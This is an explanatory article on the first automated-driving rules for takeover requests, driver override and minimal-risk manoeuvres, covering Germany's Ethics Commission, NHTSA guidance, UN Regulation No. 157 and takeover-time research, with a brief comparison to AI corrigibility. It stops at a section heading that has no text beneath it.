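# Takeover requests, override and minimal-risk manoeuvres in automated driving rules before 2020, compared with corrigibility

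## The rules, the bodies that wrote them and the levels of automation

In automated driving, hardware and software do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. Most systems work only on certain roads and in certain conditions, so at some point control has to pass between the vehicle and a person, which is called a handover. Between 2013 and 2020, public bodies in Germany, in the United States and at the United Nations wrote the first rules for handovers. A vehicle near the limit of its abilities gives a takeover request, a signal for the person to resume driving (called a "transition demand" in UN texts and a "request to intervene" in the engineers' standard). A person can also take control unasked, for example by braking, which is called an override. If nobody responds to a takeover request, the vehicle performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which should end in a minimal risk condition,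 usually a standstill.

In the same years, researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, were studying a related property called corrigibility. A corrigible AI system cooperates when its makers correct it or shut it down, despite incentives to resist. A car that gives up steering control when its driver pulls on the wheel seems to have a similar property. Whether it does depends on the details of the vehicle rules, which vary a good deal with who wrote them and what kind of automation the writers had in mind.

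### One journey at six levels

In January 2014, SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, published J3016, a scale of driving automation that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety agency, adopted the scale in 2016. NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) gives a plain-language version that sorts vehicles by "who does what, when".

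A woman driving from her village to an office in the city, for example, might have ten minutes of country lanes, then half an hour of motorway with a slow queue in the middle and roadworks near the end, then city streets.

- **Level 0, no automation.** She does all the driving.
- **Level 1, driver assistance.** On the motorway, cruise control keeps her distance from the lorry ahead. She steers.
- **Level 2, partial automation.** The car steers within its lane and also controls its speed, but she watches the road throughout and does the rest. If the system misreads the lane markings, it is her job to notice.
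- **Level 3, conditional automation.** In the queue the car drives and also watches the road. She can answer her mail, where national law allows it. Before the roadworks the car gives a takeover request, and she has to start driving again.
- **Level 4, high automation.** The car handles the whole motorway stretch. If something goes wrong there, it reaches a safe state without her, so she could be asleep.
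- **Level 5, full automation.** The car drives from door to door, in any conditions that a human driver could manage.

An operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed a system, such as the motorway queue in this example. NHTSA counted a separate system for each domain, so one car could have one system for freeways, another for parking itself and another for a mapped part of a city. A level therefore belongs to the system in use, not to the car. The same car can be at Level 3 in the queue and at Level 2 five minutes later, and the person in the driver's seat then has a different job.

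Handover matters mainly at Level 3, the only level where the safety of the trip depends on a person who is allowed to look away. Up to Level 2, the driver is already watching the road and can correct what they see. From Level 4, the car must be able to keep itself safe within its domain, so if the person inside sleeps through a takeover request, the car may stop in a lay-by but should not crash. At Level 3, the driver may not be watching and the car may not be able to keep itself safe without them. In NHTSA's 2017 chart of the levels, the Level 3 driver need not monitor the surroundings but must be "ready to take control of the vehicle at all times with notice", and the chart does not specify how much notice.

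The boundary between Level 3 and Level 4 is less clear than it looks on the scale. Override still matters at Level 4, where a driver may still be able to take the wheel. The UN's Level 3 rules eventually required the car to stop by itself if nobody responds to a takeover request, which brings a Level 3 car somewhat closer to Level 4.

### The German Ethics Commission

In 2016 Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (the Commission) to develop ethical guidelines for the technology. The Commission first met on 30 September 2016. The ministry (BMVI in German) published the resulting report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, in June 2017.

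The Commission had 14 members and was chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The other members included a member of Daimler's management board, Volkswagen's head of research and development, the president of the motoring club ADAC, the chairman of the federation of consumer organisations, a former federal public prosecutor, an auxiliary bishop, and several professors of law and philosophy. They divided the work among five groups, which covered unavoidable harm, data, human-machine interaction, ethical questions beyond road traffic, and responsibility for software and infrastructure. The human-machine group dealt with handover. It was led by Armin Grunwald, who headed the German parliament's office for technology assessment. The full Commission met five times, heard outside experts in January 2017, and went on test drives in experimental cars.

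The result was 20 rules over four pages, followed by a longer account of the discussions and the points still open. Several rules concern crashes that can no longer be avoided, and others concern liability, hacking and data. Only a few, mainly Rules 16, 17 and 19, deal with handover and stopping. They cover clarity about who is in control, abrupt handovers and the "safe condition" that a vehicle must reach in an emergency.

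The rules are advisory. Many of them contain the word "must", but a carmaker did not break the law by ignoring them, and the Commission had no power to approve or forbid a vehicle. Its influence came through the legislature, but Germany's amended Road Traffic Act, which allowed cars with a takeover request on the roads, took effect in the same month as the report, too early to draw on the finished rules. A later German act, passed in 2021 for driverless vehicles in approved areas, wrote two of the Commission's positions into law, that human life has top priority in an unavoidable crash and that the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics.

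The Commission's handover rules should also be read with some care because the Commission stated that it focused on Levels 4 and 5, where cars hardly need a driver. It conceded that the technology of 2017 did not yet meet its assumptions. It did see ethical questions in conditional automation too, and its passage on divided responsibility is plainly about a driver who may have to take over again. As one would expect, the 20 rules contain no reaction times or test procedures.

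### NHTSA and voluntary guidance

In Europe and Japan, a vehicle model needs type approval, an official certificate that it meets the technical requirements, before it goes on sale. The Commission assumed this system when it wrote in Rule 3 that driving systems need official licensing and monitoring. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA, part of the Department of Transportation, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect. In 2016 NHTSA noted that a highly automated car of conventional design that met the existing standards faced "no specific federal legal barrier" to sale. None of those standards dealt with handover.

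NHTSA filled the gap with guidance. Its first statement, in May 2013, used its own scale of Levels 0 to 4 and advised the states against allowing self-driving vehicles on public roads except for testing. The 2016 policy was much longer. The department chose guidance over rulemaking because guidance was quicker. It left open the possibility of making parts of the policy binding later and promised a new edition roughly every year.

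NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, issued in September 2017 under a new administration, replaced the 2016 policy with 12 "safety elements" for systems at Levels 3 to 5. The two most relevant here cover the human-machine interface and fallback to a minimal risk condition. NHTSA described the guidance as "entirely voluntary, with no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism". It encouraged companies to publish self-assessments of how they had dealt with each element, and left the method to them.

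A company could ignore everything NHTSA had written about takeover requests and still sell its cars. But the agency's powers over defects extend to automated driving systems, so a handover dangerous enough to count as a defect could lead to a recall. Recalls happen only after the fact, and there was no agreed measure of a good handover. As late as December 2020, NHTSA acknowledged in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* that its notices had dealt more with the design of vehicles than with the performance of the systems driving them.

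The 2017 guidance also restates a long-standing division of responsibility, in which the federal government regulates the vehicle and the states regulate the human driver. A handover needs both a vehicle that gives adequate warning and a driver who is fit and willing to respond, so in the United States it depends on both federal and state regulation.

### Two forums at the United Nations

The same division applies to the two UN bodies. Both belong to the Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a UN regional commission in Geneva whose work on vehicles extends well beyond Europe.

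WP.29, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, writes technical regulations for vehicles under a 1958 agreement. A carmaker that wants type approval for a system covered by a regulation has to pass its tests, though no carmaker has to build an automated car. Other countries applying the regulation then have to accept the approval. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that a car approved in one of these countries can therefore be sold in the rest without further checks. The agreement has 62 parties, which do not include the United States, Canada or China.

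Under the procedure in a United Nations (2026) treaty notice, the parties have six months to object after WP.29 votes for a regulation, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation, is not bound by it.

WP.1, the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, deals with the driver. It administers the road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968, which underlie many national traffic codes and put a driver in charge of every moving vehicle. Amendments to a convention bind the states that are party to it, but WP.1's resolutions are only recommendations. In September 2018 it passed a resolution on deploying highly and fully automated vehicles, which set out what such vehicles and their users should do. The resolution covered systems that need no human as a fallback (SAE Levels 4 and 5), so WP.1, like the Commission,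 was addressing automation above the level at which handover is hardest.

WP.29's framework document of June 2019 covered Level 3 and upwards. It grew out of a proposal by China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, and is best understood as a work plan that lists safety topics and gives each a working group and a deadline. Much of the list overlaps with NHTSA's 12 elements, including the operational design domain, the human-machine interface, validation, cybersecurity and a safe response to failure. NHTSA's elements were voluntary, but WP.29's list became the agenda for binding law.

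The first result was UN Regulation No. 157 on Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS). An ALKS is a Level 3 system that keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed. The original text allowed it only on motorway-type roads and at no more than 60 km/h, roughly the conditions of the queue in the example above. Requirements on takeover requests, override and stopping had until then appeared only in drafts and guidance. The regulation made them binding on carmakers.

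### From the first statement to the first regulation

- **May 2013:** NHTSA issues its first policy statement on automated vehicles.
- **January 2014:** SAE publishes the scale of levels.
- **March 2016:** An amendment to the 1968 convention takes effect and makes room for systems that a driver can override or switch off.
- **September 2016:** NHTSA issues the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*.
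- **June 2017:** The Commission reports, and Germany's amended Road Traffic Act takes effect.
- **September 2017:** NHTSA replaces its 2016 policy.
- **September 2018:** WP.1 adopts its resolution on highly and fully automated vehicles.
- **June 2019:** WP.29 adopts its framework document.
- **24 June 2020:** WP.29 adopts Regulation No. 157. The notice to the parties goes out on 22 July, and the regulation enters into force six months later, on 22 January 2021.

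### Where the texts stand now

Regulation No. 157 is in force for 57 parties, and the United Nations treaty record lists amendments in every year from 2021 to 2026. On 24 June 2026 WP.29 adopted a much broader text on automated driving systems, which Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* identifies as UN Regulation No. 185. It is not yet in force. The six months for objections began on 30 July 2026, so it can realistically be expected to take effect in late January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave the wait as about a month. The United States voted for a twin text under a separate 1998 agreement, which does not oblige countries to accept each other's approvals. NHTSA's 2017 guidance was still its latest when it opened a docket in 2026, *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*,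 to replace that guidance chapter by chapter. No draft chapter appears to have come out by early December 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists the docket's topics as emergency responders, safety management, remote assistance and post-crash protocols; handover to a driver is not on the list. In September 2026 the Department of Transportation issued a national strategy, also non-binding, which according to Holland & Knight (2026) supersedes the department's policy statements back to 2016. It is unclear whether those include NHTSA's 2017 guidance. Binding American requirements for the performance of these systems are at an early stage, as the rulemaking began only on 10 March 2026, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

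## How the vehicle asks a person to take over

Only the UN regulation covers a takeover request from its trigger to its end. NHTSA and the Commission each dealt with parts of the sequence in a sentence or two. Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended three years before the UN vote, sets requirements for the car and duties for the driver but contains no figures.

### What German law asked of the car and the driver

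Before 2017, a German driver who let the car drive and looked away risked being found negligent if something went wrong. An amendment to German law removed that risk under certain conditions. It has been in force since 21 June 2017, according to the federal government's question-and-answer page *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice*.

Section 1a covers the car. A legal publisher's copy of the act, Haufe's *§§ 1*, has the 2017 wording, under which a car with a "highly or fully automated" driving function needs equipment that can:

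- steer the car and control its speed once the driver has switched it on
- obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers
- let the driver override it or switch it off at any time
- recognise when the driver has to drive by hand
- signal this by light, sound, touch or some other perceptible means, with a "sufficient time reserve"
- alert the driver to any use that conflicts with the system description.

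The manufacturer has to declare in the system description, with binding effect, that the car meets all six conditions. The act permits automated driving only for the function's intended use. In practice, the same description will largely determine that use, and so it helps to define the driver's legal duties.

Whoever switches the system on still counts as the driver, even with their hands off the wheel. Under section 1b they may turn away from the traffic and the controls, but they must stay *wahrnehmungsbereit*, roughly "ready to perceive", so that they can take over at any time. They must take over without delay when the system prompts them to. They must also do so without a prompt if they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

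The duty to take over without being asked is hard to reconcile with the permission to look away. A driver in a motorway queue may answer her mail. Heavy hail on the roof should presumably make her look up, even without a request. She probably isn't expected to notice a missing lane marking, since she would have to be watching the road to see it. The act gives no examples. The Bundesregierung's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), the government's evaluation of the amendment, explains "without delay" as "without culpable hesitation" and adds that compliance depends on the individual case. It confirms that a driver who turns away within the conditions is not negligent, while a driver who does the same with an ordinary assistance system still may be.

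It was unclear which levels the two sections covered. In the evaluation, "highly" automated corresponded to Level 3 and "fully" automated to Level 4, and the law firm Gleiss Lutz thought that parliament had deliberately put both under one set of rules. The parliament's own research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, disagrees. It says in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) that the sections cover Level 3 only and that the drafters of 2017 were using a separate German scale. The current official text, Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), replaces both terms with "automated" but leaves the duties unchanged.

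None of the six conditions in section 1a requires the car to do anything if the driver ignores the request. The Commission's Rule 19 and the later UN regulation both went further on this point.

### From a duty to a test

A phrase like "sufficient time reserve" is too vague for a test laboratory to pass or fail a car on, though a court can apply it after a crash. The UN drafters therefore had to break the handover into things that an engineer could measure or at least inspect.

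Much of the regulation's early text came from industry, so the companies that would have to pass its tests were helping to write them. GlobalAutoRegs' database entry *UN Regulation No. 157* lists 70 papers for 2019 alone. On 9 January 2019, OICA and CLEPA, the associations of carmakers and parts suppliers, proposed wording for five sections of the draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *ACSF/ALKS* lists these as driver availability, the takeover request, information to the driver, the minimal-risk manoeuvre and the emergency manoeuvre. Germany submitted a consolidated draft on 10 January, and the two associations returned it with their own input on 11 January.

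UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the version in force since January 2023, raised the speed limit for these systems to 130 km/h and allowed them in lorries and buses. The original text, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), has the same rules on driver availability and escalation, and the same paragraph numbers for the handover. Those rules therefore date from the first version, which covered only passenger cars.

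### What sets off a request

The Commission wanted the car to be able to hand over when it "can no longer guarantee safe driving". Paragraph 5.4.1 of the UN regulation turns this into a duty to recognise all situations that call for a handover, and the manufacturer must declare the types of situation in its application for approval. The main triggers are:

- a planned event, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route (5.4.2.1)
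- an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry (2.5 and 5.4.2.2)
- a fault that prevents the system from meeting the regulation (5.4.2.3)
- the end of the conditions for switching the system on, for example if the car leaves the permitted type of road or its data recorder stops working (6.2.3)
- a driver who has left the seat, unbuckled or become unavailable (6.1.2 and 6.1.3)
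- the driver's own use of the brake, the accelerator or the indicator (6.3.4 and 6.3.5).

For a planned event, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. The regulation's other figures imply a rough minimum distance. The car normally has to wait at least 10 seconds before it starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre, and it should then aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At a steady 60 km/h, the car travels 167 metres in 10 seconds and another 35 while braking, so the request has to come at least about 200 metres before the event. At 130 km/h, the minimum is about 525 metres.

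For an unplanned event, the system only has to give the request when it detects the event, which may be late. The regulation requires a forward detection range of at least 46 metres for a top speed of 60 km/h, and 150 metres for 130 km/h. A car that first detects roadworks at those distances reaches them in about 3 or 4 seconds if it does not slow down. The driver may therefore have less than 10 seconds to take over before the roadworks, so the car has to handle the situation itself until then. Paragraph 5.4.3 requires the system to keep driving throughout the request, and paragraph 5.2.4 requires it to be able to stop before a blockage in its lane.

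It is debatable whether this satisfies Rule 17 of the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), which requires designs in which the need for an abrupt handover is "virtually obviated". The request can be abrupt, but on a generous reading the handover is not, because control passes only when the driver takes it. That reading fails for severe faults. The system may then be unable to meet the regulation's requirements, in which case it need only "aim at" a safe transition. The car may also start its minimal-risk manoeuvre at once, without waiting the 10 seconds.

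In section 4 of its report, the Commission justified a transitional period mainly by its usefulness to the driver rather than by safety. It argued that a driver who might have to take over abruptly would get no benefit from conditional automation. The woman in the queue could hardly concentrate on her mail if she might have to steer at any moment.

### Checking that the driver can respond

A takeover request is useless if nobody can respond to it. NHTSA's 2017 guidance described the person who takes over from a Level 3 system as a "receptive, fallback-ready user". "Receptive" presumably means able to notice the request and "fallback-ready" able to act on it, but NHTSA set no test for either.

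The UN regulation requires the car to give a takeover request if the driver has been out of the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt. The car must also monitor whether the person in the seat could respond. Under paragraph 6.1.3.1, the system has to treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs have each shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. The regulation's examples are use of a control that only the driver can reach, blinking, eye closure, and conscious movement of the head or body. The manufacturer can choose other signs but has to justify the number and combination with documented evidence.

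When the signs run out, the system first gives a distinctive warning. The warning must start at once, and also if the system can no longer monitor two signs, for instance because dark glasses defeat a camera that watches the eyes. If the driver does nothing for 15 seconds, the takeover request follows. For a driver who falls asleep at the wheel, the slowest sequence that the regulation permits is this:

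| Time since the last signs of availability | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | The system treats the driver as unavailable and gives the first warning |
| 45 seconds | The takeover request starts |
| 49 seconds | The request escalates |
| 55 seconds | The car may start a minimal-risk manoeuvre |

In the 45 seconds before the request, a car at 60 km/h covers 750 metres, and one at 130 km/h about 1.6 kilometres. Nobody is in a position to help the car over that distance, so the rule is only as safe as the automated driving. A manufacturer may choose shorter intervals, and the system may at any time treat the driver as unavailable.

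The test is also quite easy to pass, since someone absorbed in a film still blinks and moves their head, and so counts as available. That fits the German idea of a driver who has turned away but is still ready to perceive. Passing the test shows that the driver is probably awake, but very little about how quickly they could make sense of the traffic.

### What the driver sees, hears and feels

In its 2016 policy, NHTSA asked for indicators that could show the person in the car at least whether the system was working properly, currently driving, unavailable, faulty or requesting a handover. The policy left the form of the signals to the manufacturers. The last indicator is the takeover request, but the others matter to it too, because a driver who wrongly believes the system is on may wait for a request that it will not make.

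The Commission's Rule 16 has a similar aim. If a car still has a driver, the interface must always make it "clearly regulated and apparent" who is responsible, above all for control. Under Rule 17, the technology should adapt to how people communicate instead of requiring people to adapt to it. The Commission did not say what such an interface would look like.

UNECE specified the signals in much more detail. While the system is driving, the driver sees a steady symbol of a steering wheel or a car marked "A" or "AUTO", and a second signal easily noticed from the corner of the eye, such as a light on the steering wheel rim. When a takeover request starts, at least the second signal has to change, for example by flashing or turning another colour. The vehicle also shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, possibly with text, and adds a sound, a vibration or both.

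The request must escalate within four seconds and stay escalated until it ends. By then it must include something the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still. This can be a tug on the brakes, and paragraph 5.4.3 allows for the possibility that the tug stops a car moving at less than 20 km/h. The system must also control the wipers, the demister and the lights, so that a driver who looks up can see out. If the driver still does not react and the car starts its minimal-risk manoeuvre, the signals must change again to show greater urgency.

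Under paragraph 6.1.4, any entertainment or work that the car offers on its own displays during automated driving must stop as soon as the takeover request starts. This is probably the most effective signal for someone watching a film on the dashboard, but it doesn't alert someone reading a phone or a newspaper. What drivers may do with their own devices is a matter for national traffic law and for WP.1, which was still discussing it when WP.29 adopted the text.

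Even with this much detail, some requirements call for judgement. The instruction to take over must be "intuitive and unambiguous", and the sounds must be "loud and clear". The testing organisation decides whether a design is good enough, based on evidence from the manufacturer.

### What counts as having taken over

The German act requires the driver to resume control but does not describe the act of resuming. In the UN regulation the request ends only when the driver has switched the system off or the car has started its minimal-risk manoeuvre. During a request, a driver can switch it off in three ways:

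- by using the dedicated switch, which needs protection against accidental use (a double press, say) and works only if the driver has control of the steering
- by holding the wheel and then steering, braking or accelerating firmly enough to override the system
- by taking hold of the wheel, provided that the system confirms that the driver is attentive.

Taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the system also detects that the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead, is looking at the mirrors, or is making head movements directed mainly at the driving task. If a driver grabs the wheel while still looking at their phone, the system should keep driving unless they also steer, brake or accelerate hard enough to override it. Braking without a hand on the wheel slows the car but does not switch the system off.

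Attentiveness is a stricter test than availability because it concerns where the driver is looking. But a driver who has only just looked up could meet it without yet noticing a motorcycle alongside. No text from the period requires the car to check that the driver understands the situation, and it is hard to see how a type-approval test could have covered this at the time.

Once the system is off, the car may not automatically switch to another mode that continuously steers or controls the speed (6.2.6). Without this rule, a driver might take the wheel at the end of a Level 3 stretch, feel the car still holding its lane under a Level 2 system, and reasonably conclude that nothing had changed. The regulation does let steering support fade out gradually, and emergency braking stays on. The "automated" symbol or the instruction to take over disappears, and a warning sound plays unless the request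 already included one. This comes about as close as any of the texts to putting Rule 16 into practice.

### Who bears the risk, and how soon is "in time"

Before a request, the manufacturer bears most of the risk, because the UN regulation requires its system to recognise every situation that calls for a handover. In Germany the driver also bears part of this risk, because the driver has a duty to react to obvious circumstances.

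The UN and German rules treat the driver slightly differently during the request. Under the UN text, the system is still driving and must not endanger anyone, so the regulation does not treat it as a failure if the driver needs eight seconds to put away a laptop and take the wheel. But German law requires the driver to take over without culpable hesitation, and a court could find that eight seconds was too long. After the handover, the driver is responsible for the driving as usual.

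According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, Germany kept its rule that a vehicle's registered keeper is liable regardless of fault. This protects crash victims whoever was driving, so they don't have to wait for that question to be settled. How insurers and manufacturers should then divide the cost remains unsettled. The Ethics Commission expected accountability to shift from motorists towards manufacturers and operators, but did not specify how to divide it when a driver and a system share the driving. In the United States, the states continued to set liability rules.

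All of this depends on whether the request came in time, which none of the texts defines. The Commission asked for an "appropriate transitional period", and the German act requires a sufficient reserve of time. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), whose chairman sat on the Commission, had objected while the amendment was still a bill. *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (vzbv, 2017) has separate headings on the missing definitions of a timely request and of intended use. Parliament passed the act without specifying how long the reserve must be.

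The omission had no practical effect for several years. The German government reported that, as of April 2021, Germany had not approved any cars under section 1a and that it knew of no applications. One likely reason was that the act relied on international technical rules, which did not exist until the UN regulation. Mercedes-Benz and BMW later obtained approvals, then announced in early 2026 that they were dropping their Level 3 systems because of high costs and low demand.

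The UN regulation has the same gap, although its figures make it less obvious. Paragraph 5.4.2 requires "sufficient time" for a safe transition to manual driving but does not say how much that is. Paragraph 5.4.4.1 normally requires the car to wait at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop by itself. The regulation sets no maximum wait and does not state that a driver who has been looking at something else can take over safely within those 10 seconds.

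## How much time a driver needs

The 10 seconds in the UN regulation were originally 4. Researchers use "time budget" for the time a car allows for a handover and "takeover time" for the time the driver uses. A good time budget is longer than nearly every driver's takeover time, so the average takeover time is a poor guide for setting it. The time needed also depends on whether taking over means holding the wheel or understanding the traffic.

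### Four seconds in Tokyo

The 4-second figure came from a meeting in Tokyo on 25 to 27 November 2015. A UN informal group was amending the steering regulation, No. 79, to allow "automatically commanded steering functions", and needed to decide how long such a system should keep steering after asking the driver to take over.

Japan supplied most of the evidence, including a simulator study of motorway handovers presented by its National Traffic Safety and Environment Laboratory (NTSEL). People from the national delegations took part in the study, according to the meeting notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Results of NTSEL study on ACSF transition time* (2015). The German delegate found the test very realistic because some of the drivers had been very drowsy, which an editor's note attributes to jet lag. The Dutch delegate objected that the drivers had known something would happen, so their times were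 probably a minimum. Sweden asked why drivers had reacted faster without a warning than with one. Japan replied that people relax when they expect the system to warn them.

Japan also submitted a second set of figures, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Toyota Motor survey on the transition time from ACSF to Manual Driving* (2015). In what appears to be the discussion of that survey, GlobalAutoRegs records that Sweden had concerns about the numbers and the Netherlands thought they might be too low. The carmakers' association replied that 4 seconds should be enough and that calculations in an SAE document supported this.

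Japan then proposed 2 to 4 seconds, depending on whether the car was on a straight road, in a bend, changing lanes or about to collide (GlobalAutoRegs, *Japan proposal for ACSF automated-to-manual steering transition time requirements*, 2015). Summing up, the chair said that 2 seconds should be the minimum and that 4 were appropriate. The group settled on 4 seconds for normal operation and an immediate warning in an emergency. The Dutch delegate called 4 seconds "already the minimum", according to GlobalAutoRegs.

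The same notes suggest that the group also considered what cars could do. The delegates were worried about sudden events and faults, when the system has to keep driving for the full time the driver is given to take over. Planned handovers, such as at a motorway exit, did not worry them because the car is then working perfectly. The chair expected cars to be able to achieve the 4 seconds by the time the regulation took effect. The figure was probably a compromise between what drivers needed and what cars could manage.

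The Dutch and Swedish doubts look reasonable given how NTSEL ran its tests. SIP-adus, a Japanese government research programme, summarised an NTSEL simulator experiment from the same financial year that used 30 ordinary drivers. The automated steering failed either in a bend or in the middle of a lane change. Drivers took around 1 to 2 seconds to hold the wheel after the warning began. In the bend, most stayed in their lane if the system kept steering for more than 2 seconds or faded out. Some drivers left the lane in a quick 3-second lane change, but most managed a normal 6-second one. NTSEL concluded that drivers needed a margin of about 2 seconds.

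But this was a Level 2 system, so the drivers were supposed to be watching the road. The 2 seconds are how long a driver takes to put their hands on the wheel after seeing the bend. They have very little bearing on how long a driver who is answering her mail would need.

### The move to 10 seconds

In 2016 the group's draft still had 4 seconds, in square brackets to mark the text as unsettled. That April, NTSEL presented further results, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Results of a Study on Reduced Awakeness in Drivers Using ACSF* (2016). Drivers' blinking suggested that automated steering made them drowsier. By 2018 the group was working explicitly on Level 3. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 79* lists several papers on handovers from that year, including a Korean comparison of takeover times by demographics, behaviour and strength of warning.

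The clearest recorded reason for 10 seconds comes from another NTSEL study, which Japan gave to the group in April 2018. Michiaki Sekine of NTSEL summarised the work at a workshop that November. Sekine (2018), in *Issues related to human factors in international regulation activity*, described three scenes on a simulated motorway:

- The car approached an exit with stationary traffic on it. Drivers always had 15 seconds.
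- The system developed a fault, and another vehicle cut in and braked at 4 m/s². Drivers had 5, 10 or 15 seconds.
- Roadworks closed the lane while four vehicles approached from behind in the next lane at 120 km/h. The driver's own car was doing 80 km/h. Drivers again had 5, 10 or 15 seconds.

Until the takeover request, the drivers either watched a video on the car's built-in display or played Reversi on a handheld touch pad. Many were holding the wheel within about 5 seconds, but Sekine considered around 10 seconds suitable because drivers also needed a margin to manage the car safely just after the handover. Sekine did not calculate the size of this margin, which was about as long as many drivers took to reach the wheel.

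The study also gave reasons to doubt that more time alone is enough. Drivers given more time tended to respond more slowly, and they did not always use the extra seconds to take over more safely. Some drivers with the touch pad did not notice the request at all. The videos caused no special concern, perhaps because the request appeared on the same built-in display that showed them. Sekine suggested making the signals more urgent and slowing the car during the request.

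The UN rule on suspending built-in displays deals with the activity that worried NTSEL less. But the regulation improves on the simulator experiment by forbidding an ALKS to switch itself off when the time is up, which the simulated system did.

If the driver uses the whole budget, the system has to cover these distances without help:

| Time since the request | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
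| 4 seconds | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| 15 seconds | 250 m | 542 m |

When the UN raised the speed limit for these systems from 60 to 130 km/h, it still gave drivers 10 seconds to put down a phone and take over. At the new limit, the car must drive itself more than twice as far in that time.

### Short budgets and unhurried drivers

Other laboratories had been testing time budgets between the two UN figures. In *Time Required for Take-over from Automated to Manual Driving*, Ito, Takata and Oosawa (2016) used a simulated motorway on which the car detected an object ahead and requested a takeover, giving the driver 5 or 7 seconds. The drivers had their hands on or off the wheel and were distracted to varying degrees, but all took over properly, even with 5 seconds.

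In 2013, Gold and colleagues used the same two time budgets to compare drivers taking over from automation with drivers who had been driving manually throughout, and their result was less favourable. *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) summarises the findings, reporting that the drivers coming out of automation did worse. Their problems included leaving the lane, steering late, and braking or swerving with two to three times the acceleration. The two results are compatible because a driver who swerves late and hard may still miss the object, which is a successful takeover by one standard but a bad one by the other.

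Drivers also seem to take over more slowly when they have more time. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2019 review by McDonald and others, in which each extra second of time budget was associated with about 0.27 seconds of extra takeover time. If that held over the whole range, increasing the budget from 4 to 10 seconds would lengthen the average takeover by about 1.6 seconds, leaving drivers about 4.4 more seconds after taking over. It may not hold, since most of the studies used budgets of about 7 seconds and issued the request when the hazard appeared.

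Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, removed the time pressure. Their 26 drivers, in a simulator, could resume control when they felt ready. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, considerably longer than earlier studies had reported, and were slower and more variable when they had been reading. This is closer to an ordinary handover before a motorway exit than to an experiment with an obstacle in the road. Some drivers who are behaving sensibly will therefore need more than 10 seconds. In an ALKS they would presumably hurry, because the request escalates no later than 4 seconds after it starts, and hurrying made the handovers worse in Gold's experiment.

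The largest collection of results is a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, covering 129 studies. According to Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, the meta-analysis linked faster takeovers to urgent situations, to requests that combine a visual signal with sound or vibration, and to drivers not holding a device. Age had no consistent effect. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, give the overall average takeover time as 2.72 seconds and the range as 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

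The average of 2.72 seconds is well below even 4 seconds, but it doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, because each of the 520 values in the meta-analysis is itself the mean for a group of drivers. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times are typically skewed to the right, so most drivers are fairly quick and a minority take much longer. Allowing only as long as the average driver needs could leave that minority without enough time to avoid a crash.

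### Hands first, understanding later

Most of these experiments measure the time until the driver first steers or brakes. The driver also needs to perceive what is around the car, understand it and anticipate what will happen next, which psychologists call situational awareness. This takes longer than the first response and is harder to measure.

In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, a study for German insurers, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed each step of a takeover separately. After about 7 to 8 seconds, 90% of the heavily distracted drivers had switched off the automation, but it took about 12 to 15 seconds for 90% to have looked at the mirror and the speedometer. On these figures, 10 seconds is enough for most people to start driving but not to find out what is behind them.

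Experiments that test knowledge of the traffic directly give still longer times. Lu and colleagues (2017) showed people videos of a three-lane road and asked them to reproduce the positions of the vehicles. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) puts the time needed at 7 to 20 seconds for the layout and 20 seconds or more to judge the other vehicles' relative speeds. Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter report in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) that drivers in a 2014 simulator study by Merat and others took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 seconds to steady it. They add that the drivers could not predict when the system would disengage, which partly explains the long times.

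A driver does not necessarily need 20 or 40 seconds before taking the wheel. Following the car in front through a traffic jam does not require a complete map of three lanes, and drivers go on learning about the traffic after they take over. Gaps in their knowledge matter most if they have to change lanes first, as in the NTSEL roadworks scene.

### How many drivers need more than 10 seconds

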